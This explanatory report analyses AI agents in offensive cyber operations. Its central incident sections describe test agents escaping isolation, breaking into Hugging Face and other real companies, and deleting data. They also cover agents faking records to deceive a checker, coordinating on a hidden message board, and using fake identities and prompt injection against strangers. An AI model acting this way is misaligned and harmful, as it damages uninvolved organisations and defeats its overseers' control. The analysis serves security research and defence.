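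Agents doing security work are also exposed to this attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex in which the user only has to ask the agent to assess the code of an open-source library. Instructions hidden in the library lead the agent to run the attacker's code. The demonstration covered several models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work against a particular user.

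The user is normally the first victim of a hijacked agent, but attackers can also use the agent's credentials to harm other people. An agent with access to a person's email can write to colleagues who trust that person, and one that can publish a software package can start a supply-chain attack. Because the message comes from a familiar sender or the request has a valid key, it can pass checks that would stop a stranger.

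Anthropic's 2026 report describes a real case in which a Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services. The instructions caused the environment to reveal its credentials, including the company's keys for several providers' AI models. The attacker then used these keys to run further attacks on the company and on unrelated targets, so the company paid for the computing and the traffic appeared to come from its account. Within about four days, a follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

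Keeping real credentials out of the agent's reach, as Claude Code's proxy does for GitHub tokens, makes this kind of theft harder. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the limited credential it holds. For instance, it could add harmful code to the one branch it is allowed to change, and a reviewer would have to notice the code.

### Who gains most

Anthropic's 2026 report argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of AI prompt logs that attackers had left behind, found, however, that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI added. The study is by Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco. One person in the logs with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could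 send it. But the person depended on the model for every repair, and the model increasingly refused to help. Skilled attackers, meanwhile, built systems that produced a steady supply of zero-days. Careful attackers presumably leave fewer logs, so these logs may underrepresent the most capable ones.

Experiments with human participants can measure uplift more directly, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned such a trial from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) split 157 people into groups with and without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Each group attempted three chains of hacking tasks. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5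 points among people with technical backgrounds. But the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with finishing.

These results went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of security. The people in the trial had been given eight hours and chatbots from 2025. But no novices took part in the retest, so it did not measure uplift to novices. The researchers themselves wrote the prompts and restarted processes that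 hung. The target systems also had no defenders to notice the attack and respond.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated network, with the same list of permitted targets. The researchers also had the agent attempt the test on its own.

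| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security findings (average for people) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest score, weighted by severity | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the permitted targets | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average person in either group, but it never got past the outer part of the network. People with AI got past it more than four times as often as people without AI. This fits the 2025 espionage campaign, where a few human decisions directed many hours of machine work. However, someone working without AI had the best individual score, so an agent does not yet replace the strongest testers.

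The figures for overstepping matter most to outsiders. The p-value that Yu and colleagues report, 0.00098, implies that in 14 pairs only the person with AI went outside the permitted targets, and in one pair only the person without it did. If AI made no difference, each of these 15 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be

2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.001.

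Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions in the AI group, so the total overstates what the typical participant did. All participants had instructions to stay within the permitted targets. A criminal has much less reason to restrain an agent that strays into a neighbouring company's systems.

Agents may help skilled hackers more than unskilled ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a hacking contest with three days of challenges, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams chose whether to use agents rather than being assigned them at random, so those that used them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

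Which attackers gain most from agents probably depends on the target. Against neglected systems with known flaws, agents make the biggest difference to unskilled attackers, who could previously do very little. Against better-defended organisations, skilled attackers probably gain more, because they can recognise when an agent has invented a result, redirect it when it is stuck and make use of what it steals. Agents also let one capable person work on the scale of a team. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14 of them. The activist combined the stolen records with data from older breaches in a dark-web search tool that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement.

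## Agents that attacked targets they were not given

In several incidents in 2026, AI models taking hacking tests acted against real organisations, although no attacker had told them to. In each incident, the agent looked for a solution outside the test and ended up in somebody else's server, account or software project.

These cases became public in a different order from the one in which they happened. OpenAI disclosed its case first, on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own records. But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, other Claude models did so from April, and Google's Gemini did so in May. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own case on 28 July.

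### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must build a working exploit for a given flaw in a program. The agent shows it has succeeded by submitting a hidden text called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the fullest account of the attack, the company intended each agent to work in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through the proxy described earlier, an internal package store.

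An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran with reduced safeguards for the test, caused the rest.

Agents had got around the isolation before. During training in May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A month later they gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their traffic took it down. OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within hours, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

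The attack on Hugging Face started on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that people had carelessly left in a public dataset, and shared them with other agents. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers expose some of their secrets. At about 16:00 UTC that day, another agent ran its own commands on a production worker, one of the server processes that handle users' datasets. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers. In under 13 hours they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

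Over the next day and a half, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private collections of source code and read parts of several private datasets, and one agent copied a few private rows into a public dataset. An agent also altered a private copy of Hugging Face's code and proposed the change, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

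A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put a program online that anyone could use without logging in. The agents also took full control of the container it ran in and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found the account's login details publicly available, and OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that account.

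These parties became involved in the test only by accident. Hugging Face hosted material that looked relevant, the Modal customer ran a different hacking test, and the account holder at Organization 1 had leaked a password. An outsider would have had very little basis for predicting this attack.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as an unauthorised message board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

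Many of these agents had tasks with no valid solution. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a second AI model would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent much of their effort looking for ways to deceive this checker. They searched Hugging Face mainly to look for records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring worked.

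The agents attacked Hugging Face to get past such a checker, but OpenAI was not using one. They could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks without contacting anyone outside the company.

In its own report, OpenAI emphasizes a different motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since the agents did look for material about their tasks. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about the agents' main aim, because they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them. Many of those agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so searching for valid solutions would have made little sense.

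Agents looking for a test's answers are likely to target companies that store them, but agents looking for clues about the scoring system might target almost anyone, because those clues could be almost anywhere. One coordinating agent sent others deeper into Hugging Face's network to look for a connection to the machines running the test, even though it acknowledged that there probably wasn't one.

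The researchers describe the investigation's weaknesses at length. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of an agent's actions, which the agents had produced while looking for ways to fool the imagined checker. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The figure of 1,200 agents is more reliable than the account of their motives, because a simple text search of the transcripts gives nearly the same number.

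### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic eventually found four incidents over seven runs in its records, all in capture-the-flag tasks built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of the open connection described earlier, the agents had no barrier to break through. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

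In one task, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it instead. The model took credentials and entered the live database mentioned earlier. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

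In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Opus 4.7 assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and the test machine could reach it. A human tester could make the same mistake at first, but a competent one who noticed real customers' data would ask the client before going further, and certainly before deleting anything.

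Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package during a different task. It had found a document that told a fictional company's new programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. If Claude published a package under that name, the company's simulated machines might install it. Publishing required an account on Python's public registry, which required an email address. Claude first tried an email service that required a phone number, but it could not pay for one. It then found a free email service that the registry accepted, opened an account and published three versions of the package.

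One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Claude used credentials from the company's scanner to enter its database. Claude had not chosen this company and did not know it existed until the package ran there. The registry's automatic checks later removed the package.

Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026, which was the correct year.

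An internal research model caused the third incident. It could not reach its assigned target, so it carried out the mass scan mentioned earlier and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. It later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise and ended the attack unprompted, which limited the damage.

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. By September, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of this case, but did not consider it more severe than the other three.

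In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, arguing that Claude had reasonably believed the information it was given in the test. In September the company took a harsher view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured carrying on and had accepted the risk of harm. Both views can be partly right. Closing the network connection would have prevented all four break-ins, but Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had identified as real.

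The six runs found in July came from a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent with an open connection is to attack an outsider, because many of the reviewed runs may never have had a working connection, and an agent that could solve its task as intended had no reason to look for one.

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, although it released the transcript of the package attack. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. As of early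 December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. The OpenAI case has had more outside scrutiny, despite the limits of that investigation.

### Fake identities at the AI Security Institute

AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. Their task was to solve a cyber range. They had no permission to act against anyone outside it, though their instructions did not specifically forbid this. AISI compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs.

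AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

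It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, so a model under test was attempting prompt injection attacks on strangers.

The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour.

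AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. That conclusion is reasonable if harm means a compromised system or stolen data, but outsiders did suffer some harm if the term also covers lost time and trust. The maintainer had to deal with a fraudulent campaign, and GitHub had to help remove what the agents left behind.

The rate was 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent had left messages on GitHub offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single early success could therefore have raised the number of runs that went wrong. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious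 Code* (2026) reports that both AISI and Anthropic later found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

### Google and Meta

Google's case closely resembles Anthropic's. Irregular was testing Gemini models in May when they reached the open web through an apparent misconfiguration and broke into three companies' servers, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The models reportedly took no information. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Gemini carried out one of the break-ins by repeatedly guessing passwords. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Until then, it had been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed a security lapse, according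 to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

Meta also confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. The Cybersecurity Docket newsletter item *Meta* attributes the incident to an error by Meta's testing partner.

The number of companies involved may make the problem look more widespread than it is. Irregular supplied the tests in all four Anthropic incidents and in Google's, so these cases partly reflect one supplier's arrangements. Another tester, METR (2026), reported in August that a first scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

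### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Internet access | Agents | Harm, and who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Seized through unknown flaws in the package store | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack | Hugging Face lost credentials, private data and source code; it locked the agents out |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, January | Accidental | One | Break-ins at third parties |
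| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Accidental | One in each of four runs | User data copied and records deleted; the model did not stop itself |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Accidental | One | Package ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's database; the registry removed it |
| Anthropic, research model | Accidental | One | One company's application compromised; the model stopped itself |
| AISI, July | Deliberate | Separate runs, some reusing earlier agents' accounts | Malicious code proposed; a maintainer refused it and AISI ended the runs |
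| Google, May | Accidental | No coordination reported | Three companies entered, reportedly with no data taken |
| Meta | Accidental | No coordination reported | One company hacked |

Better isolation would have prevented most of these incidents. In the accidental cases, somebody could have found the open connection by checking before the test. OpenAI's case is more troubling because the company had isolated its agents and they broke through twice in two months.

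The accidental cases required much less skill. Claude used weak passwords and pages that required no login, and Gemini guessed a password. Attackers have used such methods for decades, and a company with good basic security would probably have withstood them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could find previously unknown flaws and combine them with leaked credentials. The decisive step in the AISI case required hardly any technical skill, since it depended on whether a maintainer believed some invented people.

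Outsiders often had to stop the attacks themselves. Hugging Face locked the agents out, Python's registry removed the package, and a volunteer rejected the code. There was only one case in which a model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Relying on outsiders to stop attacks leaves those without a security team poorly protected. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

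In the accidental cases, the companies could also argue that their models had been misled about where they were. That argument is weaker for AISI's agents, because AISI deliberately gave them internet access. But AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it still thought of them as part of a fictional scenario.

### Coordination as a threat

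A group of agents presents a different problem from a single agent, even if each member is no more skilled. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' software divided the work among copies of Claude, whereas the agents at OpenAI organised themselves. Some became coordinators and handed out tasks, and others specialised in one part of the attack. They developed rules for claiming a shared resource and for vetoing an action, and began to sign important messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

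After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, others quickly switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help other agents cheat. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left, and "recruiters" pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. A developer who assumes that each agent will pursue only its own score would not expect such behavior.

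A simple calculation shows what sharing changes. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. If they work separately, an average of 1.2 agents get in. If they share every discovery and all of them use it, the average is

1,200 × (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) ≈ 839.

The chance that at least one agent gets in is about 70% with or without sharing. Sharing determines how many others follow, and so how many intruders the company faces at once. In practice, sharing can also raise the chance of the first break-in, because one agent can finish what another started. At Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials and obtained the first secrets from the servers, and a second agent was the first to run commands there.

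The break-in may not have required hundreds of agents. A few made the main discoveries, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of attack to its research model in particular. A single persistent agent with enough time might also have got in. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have, but these mostly concerned the group's attempts to cheat the test. They also warn that the AI agents that helped them may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

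The agents often coordinated poorly. One proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Others overwrote shared files or were confident in wrong theories about why their machines kept restarting. The group also depended somewhat on its leaders. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended them. They included the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply afterwards.

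Evidence from July suggests that cutting off communication between agents is a difficult defence to maintain. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, when it replaced the package store and limited the requests agents could make to it. Within two days, agents had built a new board by another method. A few also exchanged information outside the store, including through datasets on Hugging Face.

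Stopping a group of agents does not remove the danger if other agents can use what the group left behind. On 19 July, after the original runs had ended, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model came across signing keys and code from the earlier attack in the package store. They used these to regain administrator rights, and agents went on to read 956 secrets from a system where OpenAI kept passwords and keys.

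OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of this kind deliberately. They could give the agents a proper message system from the start, rather than wait for them to discover each other. If defenders then blocked one agent, the rest of the group would still learn from its failed attempt.

Agents can also use outsiders' websites to communicate. The agents at OpenAI used a public Hugging Face dataset to send commands to the servers they had taken over and to collect the results. The agents at AISI left their offers of cooperation on GitHub, where any later agent with internet access could read them. A tester needs the host's help to remove such messages from the site, although it can shut down its own machines within an hour.

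## The capabilities an attack requires

Someone attacking a computer network has to choose a target, get in, gain control of the machines that matter and do something useful with them, usually before anyone notices. Being good at most of these tasks is not always enough. Agents have now done all of this at least once. They do some of it quickly and reliably, but they still often fail when success depends on staying hidden or on other people's cooperation.

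### The stages of an attack

Finding a target takes more patience than skill. A human attacker looks up which of a company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software those machines run and who works at the company, mostly using public sources. The amateur who breached 14 companies left nearly all of this to Claude. People still handled the separate task of deciding which victims were worth attacking in most of the documented campaigns.

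How hard it is to gain entry varies widely. Using a leaked password takes almost no skill, whereas deceiving an employee takes good writing and some knowledge of the firm. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic methods. Tests have produced less evidence about entry than about the later stages, because AISI's agents start with access to its simulated networks. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone never got past the outer part of the network.

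An attacker who gets in through a software flaw needs a working exploit. If the flaw is known, much of the necessary information is public, and a competent programmer might need hours or days to write the exploit. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a zero-day can take an expert months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model found and exploited several zero-days in real products. One of them, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker who can reach the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines the code that web pages run. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

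An exploit often gives the attacker only the limited rights of the program it attacked. Raising privileges means turning those rights into an administrator's, which takes knowledge of operating systems and of the mistakes administrators make. An expert may need minutes on a badly configured machine and days on a well-configured one. The best evidence that agents can do this outside a test network comes from Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access in less than a day.

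To move through a network, an attacker must keep track of many machines and passwords over a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the takeover in six of ten attempts.

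To keep control of a machine, an intruder needs access that survives a restart or a changed password, and a channel for sending commands. People usually do this with standard tools and a rented server. The agents at Hugging Face improvised a channel out of a public dataset. But in December 2025, AISI found that leading models were worse at keeping access to a machine than at obtaining computing power or money, even in simplified tests.

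To avoid notice, an attacker must know what defenders watch for and be willing to work slowly. Evasion seems to be the weakest stage for agents. GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate in Irregular's separate exercises on network attacks and on exploitation, but 52% in those on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well. In AISI's July incident, an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. According to AISI, that traffic set off the alert that ended the runs.

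The skills needed for the last stage depend on the attacker's aim. A spy has to recognise which documents matter, and Claude did some of this sorting in the 2025 espionage campaign. A saboteur needs to understand the equipment. An extortionist has to negotiate, keep the decryption key safe and collect the money without getting caught. The JADEPUFFER agent failed at this stage because it never saved its key.

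Because an attack needs every stage, their success rates multiply. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance at seven stages and a 50% chance at the eighth. It then completes the attack about 35% of the time:

0.95⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 0.35.

Perfecting the seven strong stages would raise this to 50%, but bringing the weak one up to 95% would raise it to 66%. Real attackers can often retry a stage that fails, so their true odds may be higher. But retries end when the defender notices, which makes the weakness in evasion matter more.

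### Which stages cost the most

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it sharply lowers the cost of stages that used to be expensive. They propose tracking this cost much as economists track inflation, by repricing a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

To choose attacks for the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches. They chose seven attack types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), interception of other people's communications, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites. They divided each attack into seven stages defined by the defence company Lockheed Martin. These stages differ slightly from the eight above. Most of the work on an exploit falls under "weaponization", the preparation of malicious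 code, and there are no separate stages for moving through the network or avoiding notice.

Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 exceptionally damaging attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The estimates were for a Google security expert of middling skill working without AI, whose time the researchers valued at $500,000 a year. They called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

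| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

At that salary, weaponization takes one expert about five months and reconnaissance about one month. The high cost of the final stage comes mostly from one case, the 2020 espionage campaign that spread through SolarWinds software. Without it, the stage's average cost falls to $16,500, or 11% of the total. In major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

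These are rough figures. They come from ten people at one company, and the attacks were chosen for their severity, so ordinary crime may have a different pattern. The basic argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. If a stage takes a share s of the total cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, the cost of the whole attack falls to

1 − s(1 − 1/k)

of what it was. Here is an invented attack on a medium-sized firm that takes 200 hours by hand. In each of the other columns, an agent cuts one stage to a tenth.

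| Stage | Hours by hand | Agent keeps control | Agent builds the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gaining entry | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Building an exploit | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Raising privileges | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moving through the network | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeping control | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Avoiding notice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Achieving the aim | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 191 | 110 |

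A gang with 2,000 working hours a year could carry out ten such attacks by hand. Automating the short stage would not save enough time to finish an eleventh, while automating the exploit would allow 18. A better exploit builder would then hardly help, because cutting the remaining ten hours of exploit work to one would save only nine of the 110 hours each attack takes. The gang would gain more from speeding up the other stages. If an agent cut the time for every stage except the last to a tenth, each attack would take 29 hours and the gang could carry out almost 70 a year. Its members would then spend about a third of their time on the last stage, where they pursue the attack's aim, such as turning stolen data into money.

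This method probably understates how much AI helps unskilled attackers, because it measures what each stage would cost an expert. AI lets someone who could never have written the exploit carry out the attack, which is worth far more to them than a 45% saving.

Income matters as well as cost. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the shortage of skilled labour used to restrict attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic attacks on many. An attempt pays if

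p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V the expected takings and c the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm would yield $5,000. At $50 an hour, the 110-hour attack costs $5,500 and loses money even if it always works. An agent that costs $20 per attempt makes a profit if it succeeds more than once in 250 tries. This calculation ignores the risk of arrest and the work of collecting the money, so the real threshold is higher. But it could still be low enough to make obscure or custom-built systems worth attacking, and those have often had little protection beyond the fact that nobody bothered with them.

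### Resources outside the code

Besides hacking skill, an agent may need accounts, phone numbers, money, computing power and the trust of real people to carry out an attack. Other people and companies control these resources and often require proof of identity or payment first. An agent can test many versions of an exploit on its own machine, but repeated requests will not persuade a phone company to give it a number.

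These resources also depend on each other. In the package attack, Claude Mythos 5 needed money to get a phone number and a phone number to get an email address. Anthropic reports that the model tried several ways to raise the money and all of them failed, so it depended on finding an email provider that did not ask for a phone number. An agent can therefore avoid the checks at stricter providers if a single provider lacks them.

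Identity checks have been harder to get past. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, tested whether models could fool a simulated identity check with a fabricated document and a matching photograph. Every model failed, although the same models could handle cryptocurrency and navigate cloud providers' websites, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. AISI expected models to do much better on the identity check once they had better image generators, so this obstacle may not have lasted. Checks on ordinary accounts are weaker. The Record reported that during AISI's incident in July 2026, the agent used anonymisation tools to get past GitHub's bot detection and create several accounts.

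Computing power matters because an agent gets further the longer it can run. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, and the model's results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money can therefore get better results from the same model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need money for computing because OpenAI was paying for it.

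Trust may be the hardest of these resources to get quickly. A volunteer who reviews code for an open-source project can look at a contributor's past work, but a new account has none. The agent in AISI's incident tried to make up for this by inventing supporters, but the maintainer still refused the code. AISI considers the margin between failure and success narrow in several of these cases, because the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. An agent that first spent months making useful contributions would be much harder to spot.

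These obstacles mainly hold back agents that act on their own. A criminal can give an agent a payment card, a rented server and a set of aged accounts. An agent can also steal what it cannot obtain legitimately, as the agents at OpenAI did when they used other people's Hugging Face credentials.

### From easy targets to hard ones

The easiest attack, which agents can carry out, is to reuse a leaked password on a service that requires no other proof of identity. This takes no exploit and may need no further stages if the account holds what the attacker wants.

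Systems with a publicly known flaw that the owner has not fixed are slightly harder to break into. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many of them with an agent's help, now or very soon. In their tests, one model also used access that a different model had gained earlier, which saved it time and money. A company that cleans up only partly after a break-in may make the next one cheaper for the attacker.

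Attacking a small firm's whole network requires much more capability, because the attacker has to chain many steps together. If nobody is monitoring the network, though, the attacker can act conspicuously and retry after failures. AISI concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, at least once it had access. AISI's test, The Last Ones, has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so the result does not extend to firms with a competent security team.

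A hardened target has up-to-date software, accounts with minimal rights and people who respond to alerts. An attacker probably needs one or more zero-days and has to use them without being noticed. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category. Hugging Face, which detected the agents too late to prevent the theft, lies somewhere between a hardened target and the small firm.

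Industrial control systems add another difficulty, since the attacker must usually cross from the office network to the equipment and then know what to do with it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a January 2026 attempt in which an attacker broke into a water utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude recognised a server that connected the office network to the industrial one, although nobody had given it any background on such systems. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a list of likely passwords. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attempt failed.

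Simulations suggest that the gap is closing. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office part of the range. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts, again without defenders. But taking over a simulated control system is much easier than causing lasting damage at a real plant, where operators can switch to manual control and safety devices work independently of the network.

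This order is only a rough guide, because a target's difficulty can change quickly. A well-defended company becomes an easy target if an employee accidentally publishes a working administrator password, and an industrial system connected directly to the internet may be less well protected than a small business's website.

### Agents that copy themselves

Shutting down an agent normally ends its attack, but if the agent could set up working copies of itself on other machines, a defender would have to find and stop every copy. Computer worms already spread this way, but a worm like WannaCry relies on flaws that its author chose in advance, so fixing those flaws stops it. An agent could look for a different flaw on each machine.

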